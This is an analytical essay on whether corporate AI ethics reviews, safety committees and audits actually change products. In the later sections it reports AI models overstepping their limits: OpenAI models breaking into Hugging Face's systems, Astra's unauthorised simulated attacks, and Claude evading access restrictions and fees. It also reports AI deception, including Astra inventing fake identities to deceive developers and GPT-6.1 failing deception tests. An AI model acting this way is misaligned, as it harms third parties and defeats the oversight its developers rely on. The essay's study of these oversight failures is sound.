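Ali and colleagues provide good evidence that ethics workers feel exposed, but not of how often their careers suffer. The researchers did not count promotions or dismissals, or compare ethics workers with other employees who delay launches, such as security engineers. Still, fear alone can weaken a review, since a worker who expects to be punished may never raise the problem.

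### Working through persuasion

Ethics workers without formal authority find other ways to get results. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to win allies for a practice the company has not made routine. One of them, Dave, asked around about whose opinion counted on a team, then made sure that person attended when he presented his findings. Kate, a doctoral student, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them build a better product.

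These methods sometimes worked, so the researchers think ethics washing is too simple an explanation. Meyer and Rowan's theory also allows for this kind of informal effort. But the same problem could get fixed on one team and ignored on another, depending on who worked there. Ethics workers spent more time with people who welcomed them and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't, although an indifferent team may well have the more dangerous product.

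Persuasion works best when the proposed change improves the product, as with the advice of OpenAI's council. Some interviewees mentioned cases in which the right solution was not to use AI for a feature, which would be hard to present as an improvement.

Commercial measures of success create a similar difficulty. James, an intern at a company that made its money by keeping users engaged, was on a team that had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its AI products alone than by slowing them down. He never saw strong enough evidence. Managers therefore kept the more profitable design by default, and critics had to prove that it would do harm.

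Frequent reorganisations made it harder for ethics workers to keep their personal influence. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. When a company reshuffles its teams, an ethics worker loses the contacts who used to answer questions or warn of a coming launch, and has to build new relationships. A company can therefore weaken an ethics team without intending to or dismissing anyone.

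### Specialists inside product teams

These interviews help test the promise that ethics work will continue after a company moves it into product teams. Interviewees had good experiences when they saw a product while the idea was still being discussed, and bad ones when a team brought them a finished model just before launch. The best argument for the move is that a specialist who sits with the engineers should hear about the idea sooner. OpenAI gave a related reason for bringing its safety and research staff closer together.

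The specialist then risks depending on the people whose work needs checking. If a product manager decides how the specialist spends the week and helps decide on promotions, objecting to a launch becomes even riskier. Moving specialists also works only if the company actually does it. If the company merely declares that ethics is everyone's job, product teams may think they have it covered. A director at a large technology company, called Siva in the study, said he had never needed the fairness team because each team had "its own standards and procedures". He denied that ethical problems had ever come up near a launch, although academics had repeatedly criticised his company for racial bias in its algorithms.

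The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether their employer had a responsible AI or AI ethics team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. Six people are far too few for an estimate, and some of their companies may not have had one, but where a team does exist, product managers who have never heard of it will not ask it for help.

To show that its ethics work has survived a reorganisation, a company could publish how many specialists it had before and after, who they report to and whether they can still delay a launch. Meta and Microsoft mostly offered general assurances when they closed their teams.

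A small minority of the people Ali's team interviewed described a more formal process, in which their companies required an impact assessment at the start of a project and sent sensitive uses to a committee for review and approval. Most of them liked it, and one said it would "catch things" that employees without training might miss. It also makes objecting less risky for ethics workers, who no longer have to ask a busy manager for a favour because the manager needs the committee's approval to go ahead.

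## Whether review committees use their power over releases

A mandatory review makes it safer for ethics staff to object, but it changes releases only if the reviewers sometimes reject a product, delay it or attach conditions.

### Microsoft's sensitive-use reviews

Microsoft's sensitive-use reviews cover projects that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. Examples in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) include a system that decides which patients get care first, a safety alarm in a factory, and cameras in public places that could discourage people from assembling. The reviews also consider foreseeable misuse, so a team can't avoid review by describing only the product's intended use.

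Microsoft has simplified how teams submit generative AI products for review. An employee answers a few factual questions, and software uses the answers to choose which requirements apply. The company has also added quality checks on this sorting, which matter because wrong answers could leave a team with requirements that are too light. For sensitive uses, the Office of Responsible AI then works with the product team on what could go wrong and how to prevent it.

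Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars for office workers, went through this process. It needed a review because it acts on a user's behalf. The reviewers and Microsoft's team of professional attackers identified three main risks: outsiders could hijack the agent with hidden instructions, it could produce harmful content, and it could make mistakes. The developers tested for these problems and added safeguards. Cowork now asks before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission, and it refuses to rate individual employees' performance. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and to customers generally in June.

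Refusing to rate employees is a real restriction, since some managers would probably have liked that feature. But Microsoft does not say whether the reviewers demanded the restriction or the developers had planned it from the start.

Microsoft reviewed about 450 sensitive uses in the year to June 2026, which is almost nine a week and nearly a quarter of all submissions since 2019. More than 30% involved agents or similar systems. Nearly 30%, or roughly 130 cases, were systems that Microsoft was building for particular customers, about a fifth of them in healthcare and life sciences. These customer systems would best test the reviewers' power, because refusing one means disappointing a customer who has already asked for it. Microsoft does not disclose how many it refused.

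It is also unclear who makes the final decision. The Responsible AI Council meets only every three months, so most of the nine cases a week must be decided at a lower level. Microsoft's account of its release process describes guidance, testing and checkpoints, but no vote and no way for a product team to appeal. An appeals process would show that reviewers can block a release, because a team would not need to appeal if the reviewers could only give advice.

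Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that Microsoft claimed to have declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. Refusals may also be rare because the company rules out some uses in advance, and employees who know this may never propose them. In its entry for the OECD, Microsoft lists "restricted uses" and "unsupported uses" alongside sensitive ones, and its responsible AI office updates the restrictions periodically.

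The public evidence that Microsoft's reviewers improve products is therefore stronger than the evidence that they stop them. In *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the company described the reviewers' work as "hands-on counseling".

### Banks, hospitals and technology companies

Committees in banking and healthcare are more likely to have an explicit veto. All five vetoes that Hadley and colleagues found were in those two sectors. The researchers contacted 35 people and interviewed 17, of whom eight worked in industry and three each in universities, government and non-profits. They avoided executives and marketing staff, who might know the official process but not how it worked in practice.

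All four interviewees in health and both in finance had a review committee, but only one of the three in technology did.

The five committees with a veto had different rules for using it. One needed a majority vote, another needed a unanimous vote, the two in finance decided by consensus, and the co-chairs decided at the fifth. Some committees scored systems against a threshold. Others reviewed a system several times during development, so they could send it back for improvement or approve it with conditions, rather than only accept or reject a finished product.

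Banks already had staff who checked the statistical models used in lending and trading, and they could add AI to that work. Everyone interviewed in healthcare said responsible AI was crucial to making trustworthy products. Technology companies more often had to build a process from scratch, among colleagues used to launching quickly. Ten interviewees said integration with existing oversight was important to success, more than cited any other factor. Six mentioned support from leaders, and one of them said that employees care if their boss does.

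The most common obstacle was a tension between responsible AI and profit, which 13 of the 17 described. No other problem came up more than seven times. Seven said colleagues saw the reviews as losing money because they slowed development, and three said their organisations put rapid deployment ahead of ethics. But two people in finance and healthcare said their organisations would not compromise on oversight even when it was expensive, because harming patients or customers would damage the organisations' reputations.

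This difference suggests that a committee can more easily keep its veto where a bad product quickly loses the company money. A bank that lends on the basis of a faulty model can lose its own money, but when a chatbot harms a teenager, most of the loss falls on the teenager's family. If so, giving a technology company's committee the same charter as a bank's would not make it equally effective.

Hadley and colleagues conclude that review committees are among the more effective forms of internal oversight. They base this on what practitioners told them and do not report how often any committee refused a system. Six interviewees did say it was hard to hold anyone responsible, especially where the committee could not stop a system, which is consistent with a veto making a difference.

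### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has a committee with explicit power over releases. Fortune (2024) listed its members as Zico Kolter, the chair and a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was no longer a member. He had led an earlier version of the committee, where he helped oversee his own decisions.

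Peters's *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* reports that the committee can delay a launch over safety concerns. Its members were also OpenAI directors, so they were independent of the managers but not of the company. They sat on the board that can dismiss the chief executive, unlike the outside advisers who opposed adult mode.

The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI made several commitments. According to an Associated Press interview with Kolter, republished by Fortune (2025), safety decisions must come before financial considerations. Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the business. He is not a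 director of the business, but he can attend its board meetings and see the safety information the board receives.

These conditions make the committee harder to abolish than an ordinary corporate panel. Axon replaced its ethics board, but OpenAI could not close its committee without breaking commitments to two state governments. However, Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

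Kolter also said that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had reduced certain risks. He declined to say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. The public therefore doesn't know whether the committee has used its power to halt a release.

### The pause in August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training. According to some reports, including *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026), it did so because researchers had rated a model called Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's posts give a different order of events.

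The rating comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm. A model is Critical if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target from only a general goal. OpenAI must then add stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

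The trouble began in July, before OpenAI warned about Astra. Other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped running its advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| 6–7 August | Concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
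| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it announced the Critical rating. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says only that the company could not rule out the rating. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also from OpenAI, gives both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, while the company's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the two-week pause followed the break-in. The reports were right that OpenAI paused and that Astra was part of the reason, but the rating was still preliminary.

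The pause also applied only to reinforcement learning on the newest models that OpenAI meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing well. Smaller-scale training and safety tests continued.

OpenAI says this caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Staff also gained the power to stop work. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

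### Who decided

OpenAI's three posts about these events all use "we" and don't identify the person or committee that ordered the pause. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, also uses "we" when it reports the Critical rating.

The usual procedure suggests that OpenAI's executives decided on the pause. In a blog post on the Astra case, Alex Goryachev writes that an internal Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more investigation. OpenAI's leaders then decide, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Altman also publicly defended the pause as something the company had always said it would do if its models' abilities got ahead of its safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

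A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in July that the committee was overseeing a review after the break-in, with help from outside advisers. The committee may also have pressed for the pause in private, or the executives may have acted early because they knew it might intervene. They might also have paused even if there had been no committee, since an attack on another company by OpenAI's own models was an obvious reason to stop and check security.

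The case shows that OpenAI will accept an expensive delay for safety, but there is no documentation that the committee used its veto. It is also hard to attribute the delay to internal review alone, because the break-in had already harmed another company and OpenAI would have faced much more criticism if it had carried on as before.

OpenAI reports that the safeguards improved Astra's behaviour. In tests where attackers tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that having no failures in these tests did not prove the model was reliable elsewhere.

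That caution was justified. Later in September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it invented fake identities to deceive software developers. The pause may have reduced some dangers, but outsiders still found serious problems in the model that passed the review.

### A cancelled release

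News broke on 28 September, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, that the company had scrapped the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had done badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more deceptive than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

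Of these cases, this one comes closest to being hard for sceptics to explain. OpenAI found a problem in its own tests and withheld a major product at a bad time commercially. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson also points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which counts against the suspicion some people will have that the decision was a publicity stunt.

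OpenAI was under outside pressure by then, though. There had been several reports of its agents attacking other organisations, and it had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that agents had accessed government medical data. Releasing a more deceptive model then would have been risky even for a company that cared only about its reputation. OpenAI also plans to build later versions on the same underlying model, so the decision was to repair the system rather than abandon it.

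Once again, the public does not know who made the decision. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for it but thinks it is "negligent and naive" to leave such decisions to a private company, partly because competitors may use the delay to get ahead. Even a strong internal committee can only hold back its own company's models.

### Rewriting the rules

A company does not have to overrule its reviewers to get a different answer from them. It can change the rules they apply.

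Google's 2018 AI principles listed uses that the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google published the principles after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company removed the list in February 2025. In a post on Google's blog explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports goals including national security.

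The new principles still call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, and Google promises to weigh a project's benefits against its risks. But the change makes it harder for a reviewer to oppose a project. Under the old rules, a reviewer who opposed a weapons contract could point to the list, and executives could approve the contract only by breaking a public promise. Now the reviewer has to convince them that the risks outweigh the benefits, and they may disagree in good faith. A committee with the same members and veto could therefore approve a project it would once have refused.

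Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing the development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic weakened the policy in February 2026. Voss reports that Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, cited competition and the company's need for flexibility to remain viable.

Reviewers have little power over a particular model if their company promises to pause only when its competitors do. Kaplan's concern about competition is serious, since if one careful company stops and its rivals don't, less careful developers may produce the same dangerous models. But a company could make that argument at almost any time, because it will nearly always have a competitor.

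Around the same time, however, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with it. A federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August 2026, but a second case was still pending in September. Anthropic risked its government business to keep a restriction on use similar to the one Google had dropped, but no ethics committee is known to have made that decision.

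It seems that a company can keep a strict rule without applying it, and can also pause without such a rule, as Anthropic did under its weaker policy. In mid-August the company said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, which outside evaluators have since examined. About two weeks later it revealed that it had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026). The pause followed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

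Vague wording makes that avoidance easier. After the Hugging Face break-in, one expert told Fortune that, on a plain reading of OpenAI's rules, the models involved had already crossed the Critical threshold. Others could dispute this because the threshold requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not say whether it thought these models qualified. When the company interprets the threshold, it also decides when the reviewers' strongest powers apply.

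OpenAI was also rewriting its framework. It announced the revision on 18 August, while it was still deciding whether Astra was Critical. The company said the existing rules did not go far enough, and the new ones may be stricter. Rules for a fast-changing technology need updating, so a revision alone is not evidence of bad faith. A revision is more suspicious if it permits a product that was waiting for approval under the old rules, or if executives can change the rules without the reviewers' consent. A company could reduce the suspicion by applying looser rules only to products proposed after the change.

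### Automating the review

In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to speed up its reviews by automating up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, employees had checked whether new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp might violate privacy, harm children or help spread false information. Under the new system, a product team would usually fill in a questionnaire and receive an instant decision listing the risks and the requirements for launch. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements.

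Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complicated issues. The documents NPR had seen suggested the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Former employees worried that product managers, whom Meta judges on how quickly they launch products, would now assess their own work.

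Automation can help reviewers if it leaves them more time for the features that need it. Suppose a company launches 1,000 features a year and 40 of them are dangerous. Its reviewers have to hurry, so they catch 60% of the dangerous ones, or 24. The company then uses a questionnaire to select only 100 features for review. The reviewers have ten times as long for each and catch 90% of the dangerous ones they see.

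| Dangerous features sent to reviewers (invented figures) | Dangerous features caught |
|---|---|
| All 40, with hurried reviews | 24 |
| 30 of 40, with careful reviews | 27 |
| 20 of 40, with careful reviews | 18 |

In this example, automation is an improvement only if the questionnaire identifies at least 27 of the 40 dangerous features. That depends on the answers product teams give, and the teams have a reason to give answers that lead to a quick launch. They may also fail to recognise a danger, which is why companies hired specialist reviewers.

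Microsoft has a milder version of this problem. It also uses employees' answers to sort its generative AI products, but people still review the sensitive uses. Either company could measure the risk by having specialists examine a random sample of the products its software classed as low-risk. If the specialists regularly found serious problems, the reviewers' veto would not be applied to many of the products it was meant to stop.

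## Whether internal audits lead to repairs

Having specialists recheck a random sample of low-risk products would be a small internal audit. A full audit covers one system, from its original purpose to its test results. A few companies have published their audits and journalists have revealed others, so outsiders can sometimes compare what a company found with what it did next.

### The five stages of an audit

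Raji and her co-authors set out the most detailed procedure in 2020. Eight of the nine worked at Google, including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who later lost their jobs there. The procedure borrows from aerospace, medicine and finance, and divides an audit into scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. A company could use it, for example, to audit a model it has built to read job applications and recommend people for interview.

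During scoping, the auditors read the product team's original proposal, ask whom the model will affect and confirm which of the company's principles apply. They then write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its likely social effects. They also look for similar systems elsewhere, and in this case would quickly find a recruiting model that Amazon abandoned. They do little work on the model itself at this stage. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and people from marginalised groups to take part, because developers may not notice their own assumptions.

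During mapping, the auditors find out who built each part of the system and interview the engineers, since several sensible decisions can combine to produce a bad result. For example, one engineer may have trained the model on ten years of the company's own hiring decisions because no better data existed. Another may have deleted the gender field and assumed that the model could no longer tell men from women. The auditors then start a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail and the effects of each failure. As far as Raji and her co-authors knew, nobody had yet used it to look for ethical risks in a large commercial AI system.

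The "artifacts" in the third stage are documents. A datasheet describes where the training data came from, and a model card describes what the model is for and how well it works for different groups. Some of these documents will probably be missing, in which case the auditors can write them or make the product team do it.

The auditors test the model only after this. They might submit pairs of applications that are identical except that one mentions a women's college, or look for unusual applications that make it fail. They rate each risk by how likely the failure is and how much damage it would do.

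In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and work out a repair plan with the engineers. The plan might be to retrain the model, change the product around it or drop the project. Every document goes into a file, similar to those that medical device makers have to keep, so that someone could later reconstruct who decided what.

Raji and her co-authors illustrate the procedure with two invented products. A smile detector for photo booths works badly for some groups, so the company might retrain it on more varied faces and ask customers' permission before using it. A tool for predicting child abuse could separate families or miss a child in danger, and the company might delay or cancel it. Because the examples are invented, they can't show whether real managers would accept such advice. The procedure also doesn't cover how a company should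 choose which systems to audit.

### What a selection-rate ratio can show

One of the simplest tests for a hiring model compares how often it recommends people from different groups. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply, and the model recommends 60 of the men and 18 of the women. The selection rates are 30% for men and 18% for women, and dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.6. American federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so the auditors would have a reason to investigate.

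They cannot tell from the ratio what caused the difference. They could learn more by asking experienced recruiters to read all 300 applications and decide who is qualified, without seeing the model's recommendations. The table shows three possible results.

| Invented figures | Men recommended | Women recommended | Ratio | Qualified men recommended | Qualified women recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
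| Model overlooks good women | 60 of 200 | 18 of 100 | 0.6 | 48 of 60 | 15 of 30 |
| Fewer qualified women applied | 60 of 200 | 18 of 100 | 0.6 | 60 of 60 | 18 of 18 |
| "Repaired" model | 60 of 200 | 30 of 100 | 1.0 | 48 of 60 | 15 of 30 |

The first two rows have the same ratio but need different remedies. In the first, the model recommends 80% of the qualified men but only half of the qualified women, so the engineers should repair the model. In the second, it recommends every qualified person, and the company should ask why so few qualified women applied. In the third, engineers have raised the ratio to 1.0 by adding 12 unqualified women to the recommendations, but the model still does not recommend the 15 qualified women it left out in the first row.

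An average for all women can also hide differences among them. If 60 of the women are white and 40 are Black, the original 18 recommendations might consist of 15 white women and 3 Black women. The white women's selection rate is then 25%, which is 0.83 of the men's and passes the test. The Black women's rate is 7.5%, a quarter of the men's.

Small numbers make the ratio unreliable. If five women apply and the model recommends one, the women's rate is 20%, and the ratio of their rate to the men's 30% is 0.67. One more recommendation would raise the women's rate to 40% and the ratio to 1.33.

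Even the recruiters' opinion of who is qualified may be biased. Raji and her co-authors add that choosing between kinds of error, such as rejecting good applicants or interviewing weak ones, is a value judgment. They expect engineers to ask how close to equal is close enough, and say the field still needs to develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. Without a threshold agreed in advance, a manager who dislikes the result can argue that the gap is small enough to ignore.

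### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter used to crop photographs in people's feeds with a model that predicted where people would look. In September 2020 users posted long images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, and complained that the preview kept showing the white one. Twitter replied that its own tests had so far found no racial or gender bias.

Twitter's researchers then repeated the users' experiment on a larger scale. They combined pictures of people from two groups and recorded which person the model selected. A neutral model would select each group equally often. In May 2021 Twitter published how far the results differed from an equal split.

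| Comparison | Group the model favoured | Difference from parity |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 8% |
| Black and white people | White people | 4% |
| Black and white women | White women | 7% |
| Black and white men | White men | 2% |

They also checked a complaint that the model cropped pictures of women to show their bodies. The model cropped out the head in about 3 of every 100 pictures, for men and women alike, usually because the crop centered on something like the number on a sports shirt.

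The researchers' paper, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), traces part of the bias to the software's design. It cropped around the single highest-scoring point, so the preview would show only the face that scored higher, even if the difference was very small. The paper also argues that statistics on this bias cannot fully capture the insult of being cut out of a photograph, and recommends giving users control over cropping instead of correcting the model.

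Twitter did roughly that in May 2021, when its phone apps began showing ordinary photographs in full and letting people preview how a picture would look before posting it. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, wrote that cropping was a decision "best made by people".

The repair reached users, but the audit was only partly responsible for it. Twitter's technology and design chiefs had promised in October 2020 to rely less on automatic cropping, seven months before the company published the audit's results. Users had found the fault and embarrassed the company into examining it. The audit replaced their anecdotes with measurements and probably made it harder to bring the old model back.

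Twitter's internal audit of its image-cropping model missed some biases. The company's researchers had concentrated on the race and gender complaints that users had already made. Twitter released the code and in August 2021 held a contest for outsiders to find other biases. The winning entry showed that the model preferred faces that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned.

### Amazon's recruiting model

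Amazon found bias in its hiring software without any public complaint. According to a 2018 Reuters investigation based on five people familiar with the project, an Amazon team began building software in 2014 that rated job applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the software was not rating applicants for technical jobs fairly. Amazon had trained it on ten years of applications, most of them from men, and it marked down applicants who used the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

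Engineers made the software ignore those words, but they could not be sure it wouldn't distinguish men from women in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

The engineers seem to have found the fault as they worked; Reuters did not describe a formal audit with stages and a final report. Finding faults this way takes less work than a formal audit and may be more common. It is also unclear how much the bias contributed to Amazon's decision to stop. The software often recommended unqualified people too, and the sources said executives had lost hope in the project. If it had been excellent at finding good programmers but unfair to women, Amazon would have had a harder time deciding whether to drop it.

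Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The company did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations, and the sources said recruiters had never relied on them alone. The main effect of dropping the tool was therefore that biased software did not rate future applicants. Whether those applicants fared better depends on how fair Amazon's human recruiters were, since the software had learned its preference from data from the company's past.

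### Twitter's political amplification

In October 2021 Twitter published *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, a much larger study of its own software that had much less effect. It examined the Home timeline, the main feed, which had used machine learning to choose and order posts since 2016. When Twitter introduced this ranking, it kept a randomly chosen group of users on a feed that showed the newest posts first. By the time of the study, this control group had nearly two million daily active accounts.

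Twitter had chosen the group at random, so its members should have resembled everyone else. The researchers could therefore compare the share of people a politician's posts reached with and without the ranked feed. Amplification was 0% if the posts reached the same share of both groups, and 100% if they reached twice as large a share of the people with the ranked feed.

In every country studied except Germany, six of the seven, the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The gap was especially large in Canada, where the ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In the United States, it also favoured right-leaning news sources. The researchers found no evidence for the common belief that the ranking amplified the far left and far right more than moderates.

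This is better evidence than companies usually have about their own products, since few run a randomised experiment for years. But the study did not explain the gap. Conservative politicians might have written posts that more people replied to, or their supporters might have used Twitter differently. Twitter said unequal amplification was a problem if it came from the algorithm's design rather than from how people used it, and that it needed to find the cause before deciding what to change. It announced no change to the ranking in response to the study.

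Twitter's position was partly reasonable. Nobody has a right to an equal share of other people's attention, and adjusting the ranking to help left-wing parties would itself have been a political decision. Dropping the ranking would also have had drawbacks. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) later compared the ranked and chronological feeds. It found that news outlets were much more prominent in the chronological feed, but that this feed was also open to a kind of spam that the ranked one resisted.

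The ranked feed still gave some people far more reach than others. In the 2023 comparison, the account that gained the most from it belonged to Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter the previous year. The news site Platformer alleged at the time that the company had added code to boost his posts, which Musk denied.

Weak auditing can't explain why the cropping study led to a repair and the political study did not. The political study's corresponding authors, Luca Belli and Ferenc Huszár, also reviewed the cropping paper before it was published.

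### Facebook's feed

Facebook's employees were more certain about what had caused their problem. In January 2018 the company changed its News Feed to promote "meaningful social interactions". According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal published in 2021, the new ranking gave a post one point for a "like" and 30 for a substantial comment, so posts that started arguments did well. Staff who studied the effects wrote that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had become more negative to get attention. One Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%.

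This was research by employees rather than an audit against written criteria, but it produced findings and a proposed fix. Facebook's data scientists suggested removing the extra weight the software gave to posts it predicted long chains of people would reshare. The company did this for posts about politics and health in the spring of 2020. According to an internal memo from that April, Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other subjects if it would significantly reduce interactions.

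Facebook replied publicly that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed, and that any ranking system would promote some harmful posts. Both points are true, but they don't address the narrower finding that Facebook's ranking promoted more of these posts than the alternative its own staff tested.

Facebook did act on another of its staff's concerns, the weight it gave to emoji reactions. The Washington Post reported that from 2017 an emoji reaction, including the angry face, had counted five times as much as a like. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. The company had already reduced the weight of the angry face, and in September 2020 it cut the weight to zero. Users saw less misinformation and used Facebook as much as before.

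The company had received two warnings about the same feed under the same chief executive. It made the change that did not reduce user activity and limited the one that might have. Because both repairs were at one company, differences between companies can't explain the contrast, and this case shows more clearly than any other here how a possible loss of activity affects repairs.

### An audit at a drug company

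*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes a late-2021 audit at AstraZeneca, a drug maker that doesn't sell AI but uses it to search for new medicines, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects. Mökander and Floridi observed the company for 12 months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

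AstraZeneca had published ethical principles for data and AI in November 2020 and wanted to know how far its staff had adopted them. Its internal audit department coordinated the audit, but an outside firm carried it out. The auditors reviewed the company's rules and procedures, then looked more closely at selected projects. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, equivalent to three or four people working full-time.

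The auditors interviewed managers and read documents, but did not test the algorithms or examine their code, training data or outputs. One employee complained, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Mökander and Floridi defend this kind of audit because it can improve how a company builds future systems and doesn't require access to trade secrets. They accept that it cannot verify how a system that keeps learning will affect people over time. In the hiring example, such an audit could establish that the company had a rule about fairness tests, but the auditors would not calculate the ratio of 0.6.

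Even deciding what to audit was difficult. The internal auditors wanted a broad definition of AI so that they would miss no risks, while some managers and statisticians did not want extra rules for methods they had used for years. AstraZeneca settled on a list of examples. The rules excluded a routine statistical test but covered an automated one that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial. The company still had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business units to identify projects for close inspection, and a unit could presumably have hidden a problem by suggesting a different project.

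Systems from outside suppliers were even harder to audit. When the auditors asked about one system's training data, an employee said that only the partner company had it and that requests for access had failed. This is a serious problem for any company that buys most of its AI. Mökander and Floridi also warn that if a company checks only the systems it builds itself, its riskier projects may move to suppliers. They recommend adding ethical criteria to the rules for buying software.

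The audit changed practices inside AstraZeneca, partly before it began. Managers who knew the auditors were coming explained the principles to their teams, and business units set up procedures so they would have something to show. One employee worried that preparing for the audit was becoming the goal. Another said the company's AI ethics team "pushed me to think about my project in different ways". That employee's project may have improved, but Mökander and Floridi chose not to measure effects on how AI systems behaved. They report that the audit led to new procedures and conversations, but they don't report any repairs.

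Their case seems fairly typical in this respect. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries, found that AI ethics audits tend to lack measures of success and reporting to outsiders.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

In July 2026 Anthropic began searching its test records for unintended actions by its Claude models on the real internet. It started with cybersecurity tests, in which it asks a model to attack a practice system that is supposed to be offline. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but someone had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet.

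The first search was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August staff noticed a set of transcripts missing from the search while they were collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software checked them for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million to Claude for a closer reading, which found no further cases as serious as the first four. Even a very large internal audit can miss incidents if it leaves out the relevant records, and in this case a request from outside the company helped to expose the gap.

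The company then looked for less serious behaviour and published its findings on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a fee or an access restriction to obtain data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal.

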